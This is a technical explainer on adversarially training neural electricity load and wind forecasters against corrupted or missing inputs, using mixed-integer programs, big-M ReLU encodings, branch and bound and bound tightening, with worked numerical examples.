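# Adversarial training of neural network forecasters with mixed-integer programming: how it works, what it costs and what can replace it

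## Forecasters, uncertain inputs and worst-case training

Adversarial training fits a prediction model so that its errors stay small even when its inputs are wrong in the most damaging way that stated limits allow. Most of the early work on it concerned image recognition. In electricity forecasting, it guards against measurements that are faulty, late or falsified. Training alternates between finding the worst input error for the current model and adjusting the model to withstand that error. For one common kind of neural network, a mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers) can find the worst error exactly. This takes a lot of computation, because each training example needs a new program every time the model changes. Faster methods either find an error that is probably bad or prove a limit on the damage without finding the error.

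### Load and wind forecasters

A forecaster is a model that maps input features, such as weather and past measurements, to a predicted quantity. In electricity, that quantity is usually the load (the total power that customers draw) or the output of a wind farm. Because storage is costly and supply must match demand at every moment, grid operators use load forecasts to schedule power stations and reserves. Suppliers use the forecasts to buy power for the next day. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) cites an estimate that a 1% cut in forecast error saves utilities several hundred thousand dollars per gigawatt of peak demand. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) predicted French national load 24 hours ahead with a root-mean-square error for 2024 of between 1,000 and 1,072 MW, depending on which weather forecast they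 used.

The features are mostly ordinary. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, used four years of hourly load from a metropolitan area. Their forecaster takes 12 numbers: air pressure, cloud cover, humidity, temperature, wind direction, wind speed, and six that encode the month, date and hour as sines and cosines. Wind power forecasters rely more on recent output. Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025), in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, predict a plant's production 15 minutes to 4 hours ahead from weather data and the latest production of that plant and its neighbours.

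Let x be the features, y the load that actually occurred and f(x; θ) the forecast, where θ stands for the weights, the model's adjustable numbers. The squared loss on one example is (y − f(x; θ))², so a 2 GW error counts four times as much as a 1 GW error. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average squared loss over past examples.

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units output max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. (ReLU is short for rectified linear unit.) While a is negative the unit is off and outputs zero; once a is positive the unit passes it on unchanged. Two such units are enough for a crude load forecaster whose only feature is the temperature t in °C:

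f(t; θ) = 50 + 2·max(0, 17 − t) + 3·max(0, t − 20), in gigawatts.

One unit adds 2 GW of heating demand for each degree below 17 °C, and the other adds 3 GW of cooling demand for each degree above 20 °C. Between those temperatures, both units are off and the forecast stays at 50 GW. Xu and Teng's network is larger, with hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 units, but its forecast is also made up of linear pieces that meet where a unit switches on or off.

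### How inputs fail in use

Developers usually train a forecaster on complete archives, but the inputs it receives in operation are worse. Weather services sometimes publish late, as Stratigakos and Andrianesis point out, and operators may obtain some production measurements only after the event. Sensors also break. Even a weather forecast that arrives on time contains some error. De Vilmarest and colleagues compared three weather forecasts for France, and the temperature differences between them had standard deviations of 0.57 to 0.74 °C.

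Tampering is rarer and harder to document. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, consider an attacker who controls some smart meters and sends readings that distort demand forecasts, which could lead to wrong market orders or needless load shedding (cutting off customers to keep the grid in balance). They cite the Industroyer malware, which triggered a blackout in 2016, and a recent US warning about state-sponsored attacks on industrial controllers at energy and water facilities. Neither example, as they describe it, involved a forecast. Xu and Teng argue that an attacker may find it easier to block data than to falsify them, since blocking requires no forged message, and add that equipment failure has the same effect as blocking. Tang, Jiao and colleagues, in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that some bad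 data get past anomaly detection and that slight changes to critical inputs can cause large forecast errors.

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, gave early evidence of how much altered inputs can worsen a forecast. They trained three neural forecasters on hourly Swiss load from 2015 to 2017, then changed only the temperature inputs, by at most 4 °F (2.2 °C). The average forecast error was 1.51% to 1.68% on clean data. It rose to between 9.04% and 12.72% when they chose the changes using a substitute network, and to between 11.68% and 13.09% when they repeatedly queried the real forecaster. Neither attack required knowledge of the forecaster's weights. They also used forecasts that the attacks had pushed downwards to schedule seven generators in a simulated system. Over ten weeks, load shedding occurred on 27% of days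 under the substitute-network attack and 31% under the query attack, and on at least 85% of days the load changed faster than the scheduled generators could follow. The simulated grid was simple and had no transmission lines, so the forecast errors are firmer evidence than the outages. Both attacks search by following gradients, which doesn't guarantee finding the worst temperature change, so the true worst-case error may have been higher.

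Ordinary input faults can change which forecaster is the best choice. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) injected eight kinds of simulated fault, including drift, noise, stuck readings and gaps, into the inputs of forecasters for four data sets. One task was to predict a wind turbine's power over the next six hours from 65 input channels. On clean turbine data, a convolutional network and a simple linear model slightly beat a recurrent network, but the recurrent network had the lowest error when each model was tested on the fault that hurt it most. The benchmark also tested adversarial training that used an approximate, gradient-based search for bad inputs. This training made forecasters less sensitive to faults on the turbine and air-quality data, where wrong values did the most harm, but more sensitive on road-traffic data,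 where lost readings did the most harm. The simulated faults were injected only one at a time, but the opposite result on traffic data is a good reason to specify which failures a model should withstand.

A large forecast error does not necessarily cause a large financial loss. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attacked a neural forecaster of German day-ahead electricity prices that industrial plants could use to shift production into cheap hours. When the input changes were small enough to be hard to notice, the plants kept about 90% of the financial advantage of flexible production. The attack used ten gradient steps, which they acknowledge do not solve the underlying maximisation, so a stronger attack might leave the plants with less.

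### Two uncertainty sets

An uncertainty set is the collection of input errors or missing-feature patterns that the developer wants to protect the model against. Two such sets cover most of the cases above.

With bounded errors, the simpler kind, the forecaster receives x + δ in place of x, and every entry of the perturbation δ lies between −ε and ε. In the two-unit example, a reading of 18 °C with ε = 3 could reach the forecaster as anything from 15 to 21 °C. A single ε for all features makes sense only after the developer has put them on a common scale. Xu and Teng scale their features to between 0 and 1 and consider an ε above 0.2 unrealistic. Chen and colleagues perturbed only temperature, with a limit of 2.2 °C. That limit is three to four times the standard deviation between the French weather forecasts, so their attack was well outside everyday forecast error.

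For missing features, let αⱼ equal 1 if feature j is missing and 0 if it is present. The budget γ is the largest number of features that may be missing at once, so the αⱼ may add up to at most γ. Calendar features never go missing, and their αⱼ stays at 0. When a feature does go missing, the operator's software inserts a fixed value cⱼ, and the forecaster receives

(1 − αⱼ)·xⱼ + αⱼ·cⱼ.

The choice of cⱼ can affect how much a missing feature distorts the forecast. According to *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of models under sensor failure, the simplest repair is to insert the feature's average over the training data. That average is zero if the developer has standardised the features. Stratigakos and Andrianesis also use zero as the placeholder. On Xu and Teng's scale from 0 to 1, however, zero is the lowest value, and it distorted their forecasts more than the average did.

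Even an average can be far from the day's actual value. Suppose the temperature is missing in the two-unit example and the software inserts the yearly mean of 12 °C. On a mild 18 °C day, the forecast rises from 50 to 60 GW, whereas an error of up to 3 °C could raise it by at most 4 GW. Training a model against small errors therefore does little to prepare it for missing inputs.

### The robust training problem

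Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the inputs as recorded. Robust training minimises the average loss after each input has taken its worst value within the uncertainty set. For n examples and bounded errors, the problem is

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ))² ], with every entry of δᵢ between −ε and ε.

For missing features, the maximum runs over the patterns α that respect the budget, and the filled-in input replaces xᵢ + δᵢ. The maximisation in brackets is the inner problem, which finds the member of the uncertainty set that makes the loss largest for fixed weights. The outer problem is to choose the weights that make this worst-case loss smallest. In the two-unit example, reducing the heating weight from 2 to 1 would lessen the effect of a reading that is too cold on the forecast, but it would also make the forecast too low on days that really are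 cold. The chosen weights must balance these two effects over all the training examples.

Formulations differ in where they take the maximum. The formula above uses a separate worst case for each example. Stratigakos and Andrianesis instead look for one missing-feature pattern that is worst for the whole data set. This is a milder requirement, since a pattern that ruins one hour's forecast may hardly affect the next. Tang and colleagues take the maximum over the examples as well, so the loss depends only on the worst example. In all three versions, enlarging the uncertainty set can raise the worst-case loss for given weights but never lower it, and Stratigakos and Andrianesis warn that a large set may produce an overly conservative model.

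The inner problem is harder than the outer one, which resembles ordinary training and can use the same gradient steps once the worst inputs are known. For example, when the two-unit forecaster has a reading of 18 °C, a true load of 50 GW and ε = 3, both units are off at that reading, so the forecast is flat there and its slope doesn't indicate which way to move. A search that starts slightly above 20 °C climbs to 21 °C, where the forecast is 53 GW and the squared loss is 9. The true worst case is at 15 °C, where the forecast is 54 GW and the loss is 16. Checking both ends of the range is easy with one feature, but with many features and dozens of units the number of places to check can become enormous. In principle, 70 hidden units have 2⁷⁰ on-off combinations, although far fewer can occur for any given input range.

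The number of missing-feature patterns is finite, so a computer can try them all when there are few. Six features that may fail and a budget of 3 give 42 patterns, but forty features and a budget of 10 give about 1.2 billion to check for each example and each setting of the weights. Tang and colleagues stated the full min-max problem but then simplified it, arguing that regenerating the bad examples at every step takes too long. They instead multiplied randomly chosen inputs by a scaling factor once, before training began. This removes the inner problem, so the model is no longer trained against the worst case.

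### Mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. Here those variables are 0 or 1 and show whether a feature is missing or whether a hidden unit is on. The big-M encoding expresses each ReLU unit as linear constraints with one 0-1 variable, which turns the search for the highest or lowest forecast into a MILP.

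If the variables could take fractional values, the problem would be a linear program, which software solves quickly even at large sizes. Branch and bound, the usual method for solving MILPs, makes use of this. For example, suppose an attacker wants to raise a forecast by blocking some of three measurements. Blocking A adds 60 MW and takes 3 hours, B adds 33 MW and takes 3 hours, and C adds 20 MW and takes 2 hours. The attacker has 5 hours, and the effects add up.

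1. **Relax.** Let each variable take any value between 0 and 1. The best plan is now to block all of A and two-thirds of B, for 82 MW. Nobody can block two-thirds of a measurement, but the figure is useful: no real plan can exceed 82 MW.
2. **Branch.** Split the problem on the fractional variable. In one branch B stays unblocked, and in the other the attacker blocks it.
3. **Bound.** Solve the relaxation in each branch. Without B, the best plan is to block A and C, for 80 MW, and this plan contains no fractions, so the attacker could carry it out. With B, the relaxed optimum is 73 MW.
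4. **Prune.** No plan that includes B can beat 73 MW, and the attacker already has one worth 80 MW. The solver drops that branch without examining the plans inside it.

No branches remain to search, so 80 MW is the proven optimum. In a larger problem, the solver keeps splitting until every branch has ended in a whole-number solution, been proved impossible or been pruned. The time this takes depends mostly on how close the relaxed values are to the true ones. The solver can prune early when the relaxations are tight, but when they are loose, the number of branches can double with each additional 0-1 variable. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns the best whole-number solution so far and the highest bound among the open branches, and the true worst case lies between them.

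## How the worst-case forecast becomes a mixed-integer program

The inner problem is not a linear program, for two reasons. First, the squared loss is not linear in the forecast. Solving two problems instead of one removes this obstacle. Second, the forecast is not linear in the inputs, because it bends wherever a ReLU unit switches on or off. Giving each ReLU unit a 0-1 variable solves this, provided that the developer knows how large or small the unit's input can get.

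### The lowest and highest reachable forecasts

Take one example with target y and keep the weights fixed. The members of the uncertainty set produce a range of forecasts, with a lowest value p and a highest value q. The squared loss (y − f)² is convex in the forecast f, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. Over any range, a bowl is highest at one of the two ends, so the worst-case loss is

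max{ (y − p)², (y − q)² }.

Xu and Teng use this argument to replace maximising the loss with two simpler problems, minimising the forecast and maximising it, which both have linear objectives. The argument also covers the absolute error and the quantile loss, which penalises forecasts that are too high and too low at different rates, because both losses are convex in the forecast.

Either the lowest or the highest forecast can give the larger loss. In the earlier temperature example, where the forecast could be anything from 50 to 54 GW, the highest forecast gave the larger loss because the true load was 50 GW. If the true load were 53 GW, the lowest forecast would give the larger loss, which would be 9. The developer can find p and q without the target and needs it only to compare the two losses.

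A forecaster with two features that can go missing is small enough to work through by hand. It has two hidden units and no particular physical meaning:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- f = 2h₁ + h₂

The example to protect has x = (0.6, 0.8) and y = 1, and the software replaces a missing value with 0. With a budget of γ = 1, three patterns of missing values are possible.

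| Missing feature | Input to h₁ | Input to h₂ | Forecast | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| x₁ | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| x₂ | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The forecasts range from 0.3 to 1.5, so the worst-case loss is 0.49, which occurs when x₁ is missing. A mixed-integer program has to find the same answer without listing the patterns.

### ReLU units as linear constraints

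Let a be a unit's input, meaning the weighted sum plus the constant, and suppose that a always lies between known limits l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The big-M encoding represents the output z = max(0, a) with one 0-1 variable v and four inequalities:

- z ≥ a
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ u·v
- z ≤ a − l·(1 − v)

When v = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0, which together with the second forces z = 0. The first then holds only if a is zero or negative, so the unit is off. The fourth becomes z ≤ a − l, which z = 0 always satisfies because a is never below l.

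When v = 1, the fourth inequality becomes z ≤ a, which together with the first forces z = a. The second then holds only if a is zero or positive, so the unit is on. The third becomes z ≤ u, which again excludes nothing. The encoding therefore reproduces the unit exactly. Its name comes from the large constants, traditionally written M, that make an inequality exclude nothing for one value of the 0-1 variable. Here those constants are u and −l.

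The next layer's inputs are weighted sums of these outputs, so they are linear in the z variables, and the same four inequalities apply to every layer. Grimstad and Andersson (2019) report in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* that many researchers had already used this formulation to study how networks behave when their inputs are bounded.

Some units need no 0-1 variable. If u is zero or negative, the unit is off for every member of the uncertainty set and its output is 0. If l is zero or positive, the unit is always on and its output equals a. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) call such units stable in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Only an unstable unit, which can be on or off within the uncertainty set, needs a 0-1 variable v. In one of their classifiers of handwritten digits, an average of 121 of the 4,804 units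 were unstable when each pixel could change by up to a tenth of its range.

Branch and bound begins by letting v take fractional values. The limit z ≤ u·v rises with v and the limit z ≤ a − l·(1 − v) falls with it, so z can be largest where the two are equal, at v = (a − l)/(u − l). This gives

z ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of z against a, this limit is a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The relaxed unit can take any output between the true ReLU curve and that line. The largest possible error is zero at both ends and peaks at a = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows up to −u·l/(u − l). For h₁, with limits of −0.7 and 0.7, that peak is 0.35.

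Tjeng and colleagues note that the resulting triangle is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU curve between l and u. A linear constraint on a and z alone therefore cannot shrink it without cutting off real outputs. Stronger encodings exist, but they must also include the unit's separate inputs and need more constraints.

### Missing features and the budget

Missing features are easy to include in the program. The value that reaches the network, (1 − αⱼ)·xⱼ + αⱼ·cⱼ, is linear because xⱼ and cⱼ are known for any given example and only αⱼ varies. The program needs one binary variable for each feature that can go missing and one constraint for the budget, Σⱼ αⱼ ≤ γ. Xu and Teng's load forecaster has 6 such features and 70 hidden units, so each program has at most 76 binary variables.

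The same variables can cover missing features and bounded errors together. The value sⱼ that reaches the network then has to satisfy

(1 − αⱼ)(xⱼ − ε) + αⱼ·cⱼ ≤ sⱼ ≤ (1 − αⱼ)(xⱼ + ε) + αⱼ·cⱼ.

If the feature is present, sⱼ can be anything within ε of the recorded value. If it is missing, both limits on sⱼ equal cⱼ. Combining the two cases adds no 0-1 variables.

For the worked example, the whole program is to minimise, and then to maximise, 2h₁ + h₂ subject to

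- s₁ = 0.6(1 − α₁), s₂ = 0.8(1 − α₂) and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1
- a₁ = s₁ − s₂ + 0.1 and a₂ = s₁ + s₂ − 0.5
- h₁ ≥ a₁, h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≤ 0.7v₁ and h₁ ≤ a₁ + 0.7(1 − v₁)
- h₂ ≥ a₂, h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≤ 0.9v₂ and h₂ ≤ a₂ + 0.5(1 − v₂)
- α₁, α₂, v₁ and v₂ each equal to 0 or 1.

Only the α variables, which indicate which measurements are missing, represent a real choice. Once they are fixed, so are the network's inputs, and running the network once gives the forecast and the state of every unit, which the v variables record. The number of patterns of missing features therefore limits the search. Six features allow at most 64 patterns, however many hidden units the network has.

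There is no such limit when the errors are bounded. The inputs vary continuously, the program has no α variables, and all of the 0-1 variables belong to ReLU units. The solver searches over combinations of on and off units.

A linear forecaster is the opposite case, with α variables but no v variables. Each missing feature shifts the forecast by a fixed amount, so the worst pattern consists of the γ features with the largest harmful shifts, or all the harmful ones if there are fewer than γ. Sorting the shifts finds this pattern. The relaxation is also exact, because blocking half of one feature and half of another never does more harm than fully blocking the more harmful of the two. Fractions appeared in the earlier example of an attacker with 5 hours because the measurements took different lengths of time to block. In a ReLU network, they can appear even when the budget only counts features.

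### Limits on each unit's input

Every unstable unit needs its own bounds l and u before the solver can start. Interval propagation is the way to get them that takes the least computation, and it starts from a range for each input. For missing features, Xu and Teng use the range between the recorded value xⱼ and the replacement cⱼ. For bounded errors, the range is xⱼ − ε to xⱼ + ε.

A unit's upper limit u is the sum of its constant and its weighted inputs, with each input at the top of its range if its weight is positive and at the bottom if its weight is negative. The lower limit l uses the opposite ends. The unit's output then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and these output ranges become the input ranges for the same calculation in the next layer.

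In the worked example, x₁ ranges from 0 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0 to 0.8. The limits for the first unit are 0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 and 0.6 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.7. Those for the second are 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.9. Both units are unstable because their lower limits are negative and their upper limits are positive.

As printed, Xu and Teng's recursion replaces negative limits with zero at the input layer as well as after each ReLU. This is harmless for weather features scaled to between 0 and 1, but the sine or cosine of the hour can be negative, and replacing its negative limits with zero could make later limits wrong. Xu and Teng also advise widening the input ranges slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver.

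Limits that are too tight give wrong answers. Suppose the developer sets l₁ to −0.5 instead of −0.7. Losing x₁ makes the first unit's input −0.7. With v₁ = 0, the fourth inequality then requires h₁ ≤ −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2, which contradicts h₁ ≥ 0. With v₁ = 1, it requires h₁ ≤ −0.7, which is also impossible.

The program has therefore excluded the most harmful pattern. The solver reports a lowest forecast of 0.9 and a highest of 1.5, for a worst-case loss of 0.25, about half the true value. It gives no warning because it has correctly solved the wrong program. Xu and Teng note this danger and add that the limits must at least contain the units' inputs at the true optimum. Nobody knows the optimum in advance, so in practice the limits have to contain every unit input that the uncertainty set can produce. They may miss some of these inputs if they were computed before a weight update or taken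 from the range of values seen on clean training data.

### The relaxation of the worked example

Interval propagation can continue to the output to bound the forecast itself. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 0.7 and h₂ between 0 and 0.9, the forecast lies between 0 and 2.3. The true maximum is only 1.5. The forecast cannot reach 2.3 because h₁ equals 0.7 only when x₂ is missing, and h₂ equals 0.9 only when x₂ is present.

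The linear relaxation of the full program gives a tighter forecast range, 0.2 to about 1.786, because it ties the two units to the same inputs. The true range is 0.3 to 1.5, so the relaxed range is still too wide at both ends. Relaxing one group of variables at a time reveals a different cause for each error.

| Variables that may be fractional | Lowest forecast | Highest forecast |
|---|---|---|
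| none | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| missing-feature variables α | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| ReLU variables v | 0.3 | 1.786 |
| both | 0.2 | 1.786 |

At the low end, the relaxation's solution is α₁ = α₂ = 0.5, so each feature is half missing and the network receives (0.3, 0.4). The first unit's input is then 0 and the second's is 0.2. The real network would also forecast 0.2 from those values, so the ReLU units contribute no error. All of the error comes from the half-missing features, which are impossible in practice because a measurement either arrives or does not.

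The mixture is attractive because of the bend in h₁. Blocking x₂ alone lowers h₂ by 0.8 but raises 2h₁ by 1.4. Blocking half of x₁ and half of x₂ lowers h₂ by 0.7 and leaves h₁ just short of switching on.

At the high end, the missing-feature variables are whole numbers, with x₁ present and x₂ missing. The first unit's input is 0.7, which equals its upper limit, and there the relaxed output is exact. The second unit's input is 0.1 and its true output is 0.1, but the relaxation allows

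0.9 × (0.1 + 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.386,

with v₂ at about 0.43. The extra 0.286 accounts for the whole difference between 1.786 and 1.5.

ReLU errors appear only at the high end here because both output weights are positive. Minimising the forecast pushes the relaxed units down onto the true ReLU curve, and only maximising it can move them into the space above. If an output weight were negative, minimising the forecast would push that unit up towards the straight line, and ReLU errors would appear at the low end too.

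Branch and bound removes each error with one split. To find the lowest forecast, the solver splits on α₁. If x₁ is present, the relaxed minimum is 0.8. If x₁ is missing, the budget forces x₂ to be present, so the forecast is 0.3 and no variable is fractional. The solver can discard the first branch because every forecast in it is at least 0.8.

To find the maximum forecast, the solver splits on v₂. Setting v₂ = 0 requires a₂ to be zero or negative, which is impossible when at most one feature is missing. Setting v₂ = 1 makes h₂ equal to a₂ and lowers the upper bound to 1.5. The forecast is exactly 1.5 when x₂ is missing, so 1.5 is the maximum.

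A developer who stops before branching still has a certified bound on the loss. The relaxed range of 0.2 to 1.786 limits the squared loss to 0.64, compared with a true worst case of 0.49. The interval range of 0 to 2.3 gives a much weaker limit of 1.69, but it can be computed without a solver, which is why some methods train on interval bounds.

### Why loose limits slow the solver

Wide limits keep the program correct but enlarge the triangle around each ReLU curve. If the developer skips the interval calculation and uses limits of −10 and 10 for both units of the worked example, the true answers stay the same, but the relaxed maximum rises from 1.786 to 15.75. In a larger network, a bound this loose would prevent almost all early pruning.

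Depth makes the problem worse because interval propagation treats the outputs of one layer as if they could vary independently, although they depend on the same inputs. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that the constants therefore typically grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Solving two small optimisation problems for each unit gives tighter limits. One minimises the unit's input and the other maximises it, subject to all the constraints on earlier layers. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) relaxes the 0-1 variables in these problems, so finding each limit requires solving only one linear program. A network with 70 hidden units needs up to 140 linear programs per example before the main search begins.

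In the worked example, the interval limit of −0.5 for the second unit corresponds to both features being missing, which the budget forbids. A linear program that includes the budget shows that a₂ is never below 0.1, so the second unit is always on and needs no 0-1 variable. This tightening lowers the relaxed maximum from 1.786 to exactly 1.5. The relaxed minimum stays at 0.2, because tighter limits on the ReLU units do not prevent features from being half missing in the relaxation.

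With bounded errors, the inputs vary independently, so interval propagation gives exact bounds for the first layer, and Tjeng and colleagues use only that method there. A budget on missing features makes the inputs dependent on each other, so linear programs can give tighter bounds from the first layer onwards.

Tjeng and colleagues also measured how much poor limits slow the solution. Their full method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image on the digit classifier with 4,804 units. When they computed the limits for all possible images, not just those close to the one under test, the average time in the main search rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. When they replaced each pair l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the total time rose to about 4,600 seconds, most of it spent computing the limits. A load forecaster with a dozen inputs and 70 units is a far smaller problem,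 so the size of the slowdown may differ, but poor limits should still slow the solution.

Tightening the limits also takes time. Tjeng and colleagues run interval propagation first and solve linear programs only for units that still appear unstable, which roughly halved their preparation time. Grimstad and Andersson found that tightening can shorten solution times considerably. However, *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that very little work had examined whether the time saved in the search exceeds the time spent on tightening. This matters more in training than in a single test of a finished network, because each weight update makes the old limits unreliable.

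### One missing pattern for the whole data set

So far, each example has had its own worst case. Stratigakos and Andrianesis instead use one pattern for all examples. Finding each example's lowest and highest forecasts is then not enough, because the same pattern can raise some forecasts and lower others.

The failure occurs in a second example with x = (0.1, 1.5), y = 1.1, the same network and the same budget of one missing feature.

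| Missing feature | First forecast (y = 1) | Second forecast (y = 1.1) | Average forecast | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| x₁ | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

The worst common pattern is the one with x₂ missing, which has an average loss of 0.37. It produces neither the lowest nor the highest average forecast, because the rise in the first forecast largely cancels the fall in the second. A search for the lowest and highest average forecasts would find the pattern with x₁ missing and the complete data, and give a worst case of 0.25.

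Solving each example separately also gives the wrong answer. The loss is highest without x₁ for the first example and without x₂ for the second, and it is 0.49 in both cases. The average, 0.49, is a valid upper limit on the damage from a common pattern, but no common pattern reaches it. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) describes the same effect in image classifiers, where two images can each have a harmful perturbation even though no single perturbation harms both.

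An exact program for the common pattern has one set of α variables and a separate copy of the network for every example, each with its own v variables. Banerjee and Singh count up to k times as many 0-1 variables for k examples as for one, and consider an exact solution impractical even for small networks. With separate patterns, one pass over Xu and Teng's data set of about 32,000 examples requires solving 64,000 programs, each with at most 76 of these 0-1 variables, and many processors can solve them in parallel. A common pattern requires solving one program with up to 2.24 million ReLU variables.

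The objective also becomes harder to maximise, because it is now a sum of squared errors. Stratigakos and Andrianesis describe this as a non-convex problem that is hard to solve, and they use a greedy search instead of an exact one. Switching to absolute errors would make the objective linear again, but each example would need another 0-1 variable to indicate whether its forecast is too high or too low.

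When few features can fail, testing every pattern of failures directly avoids the need for a mixed-integer program. Testing all 64 patterns of six features on 32,000 examples takes about two million runs of the network, with no solver and no limits on the units. The mixed-integer program is useful only when there are too many patterns to list. If the examples must share one pattern, the program is also hardest to solve then, because of the copies of the network it contains.

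Which version to use depends on the failure. A sensor that stays broken for weeks removes the same feature from every forecast, which resembles a common pattern. An attacker who can choose which features to remove each hour calls for a separate pattern per example. Xu and Teng write their adversarial loss with one pattern for all the data, but their training step finds a separate pattern for each example. The average loss under separate worst-case patterns is at least as large as the worst average loss under a common pattern, so their training step trains the forecaster against an adversary at least as strong as the one in their formula.

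## Training with an exact adversary

An exact adversary is a procedure that solves the inner problem to proven optimality. A mixed-integer programming solver can serve as one during training.

### The training loop

Training runs in epochs, each of which is one pass over all the training examples. Within an epoch, the software takes the examples in small batches. For missing features, it does the following with each batch:

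1. Hold the weights θ fixed and compute the limits l and u for every hidden unit, separately for each example.
2. For each example, solve one mixed-integer program for the lowest forecast and another for the highest.
3. Compare the two squared losses, keep the pattern α that gives the larger one, and fill in the missing values.
4. Run the network on the filled-in inputs and compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, treating the patterns as constants.
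5. Move the weights a small step against the gradient and go on to the next batch.

Step 2 can treat each example separately because each perturbation affects only its own example. Averaging the separate maxima therefore gives the same result as maximising the average over all the perturbations together, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out.

Only step 2 uses mixed-integer programming. The weights enter each program as known coefficients, and the unknowns are the missing features, the states of the units and their outputs. Gradient descent adjusts the weights. Stratigakos and Andrianesis describe Xu and Teng's version of this method as expressing the network's training as a mixed-integer problem that has to be solved repeatedly, which could be misread as saying that the solver chooses the weights. If the weights were unknown too, the program would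 contain products of weights and unit outputs, so it would no longer be linear, and it would have to cover all the training examples at once. Some researchers do optimise weights by integer programming, but that is a different and much larger problem.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017) described exact procedures as too computationally demanding to build easily into robust training and too hard to scale even to medium-sized networks. But a load forecaster with 70 hidden units is small enough that it is reasonable to try one.

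### Danskin's theorem

Step 4 treats the worst pattern as a constant, although it depends on the weights. The justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write g(θ, α) for the loss with weights θ and pattern α, and φ(θ) for the worst-case loss, the maximum of g over all allowed patterns. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the conditions. The uncertainty set must be compact, which holds for any finite list of patterns and for errors between −ε and ε. The loss must be differentiable in the weights for every member of the set, and its gradient must vary continuously. The slope of the worst-case loss in a direction h is then

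φ′(θ; h) = max over α* of h · ∇g(θ, α*),

where α* runs over all the patterns that attain the maximum. If there is only one, the worst-case loss has an ordinary gradient:

∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, α*).

With missing features, this holds because each pattern has its own loss curve as the weights change, and φ equals the highest curve at every point. If one curve is strictly above the others at the current weights, it stays above them after a small enough change in the weights. φ and that curve are therefore equal near the current weights, so they have the same slope there.

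The two-unit forecaster from the previous section can illustrate a training step, using its example with x = (0.6, 0.8), y = 1 and at most one missing feature. In this illustration, training adjusts only the output weights in f = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, which start at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The forecast is 0.9w₂ with complete data, 0.3w₂ without x₁, and 0.7w₁ + 0.1w₂ without x₂. With w₁ held at 2, the squared losses are as follows.

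| Missing feature | w₂ = 1 | w₂ = 1.21 | w₂ = 1.5 | w₂ = 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 4.00 |
| x₁ | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| x₂ | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

At the start, the solver finds that losing x₁ is the worst case. The gradient of the loss in that case is 0 for w₁ and −0.42 for w₂, so a step of size 0.5 raises w₂ to 1.21. The worst-case loss falls from 0.49 to 0.41.

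The table also shows why the solver has to run again after each step. If the software kept training on the first pattern, it would push w₂ towards 3.33, where the loss without x₁ is zero. But at that value, the forecast with complete data would be 3 instead of 1. Losing x₁ stops being the worst case once w₂ passes 1.5, and the software can detect this only by solving the inner problem again.

ReLU networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because a unit's output has no derivative where its input is exactly zero. Madry and colleagues argue that these points are so rare that training will never encounter them. This is plausible for missing features, where the network can receive only a finite number of inputs, but less convincing for an exact adversary with bounded errors. A piecewise linear forecast can peak at a bend, where some unit's input is exactly zero, and the solver will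 then pick that point.

### Ties and missed worst cases

The condition that the worst pattern be unique can't be dropped. Madry and colleagues derived a corollary without it, that a step against the gradient at any worst-case input reduces the worst-case loss if the gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* with a counterexample in which the step increases the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. The original proof establishes only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, and at a kink it can rise in the opposite direction too.

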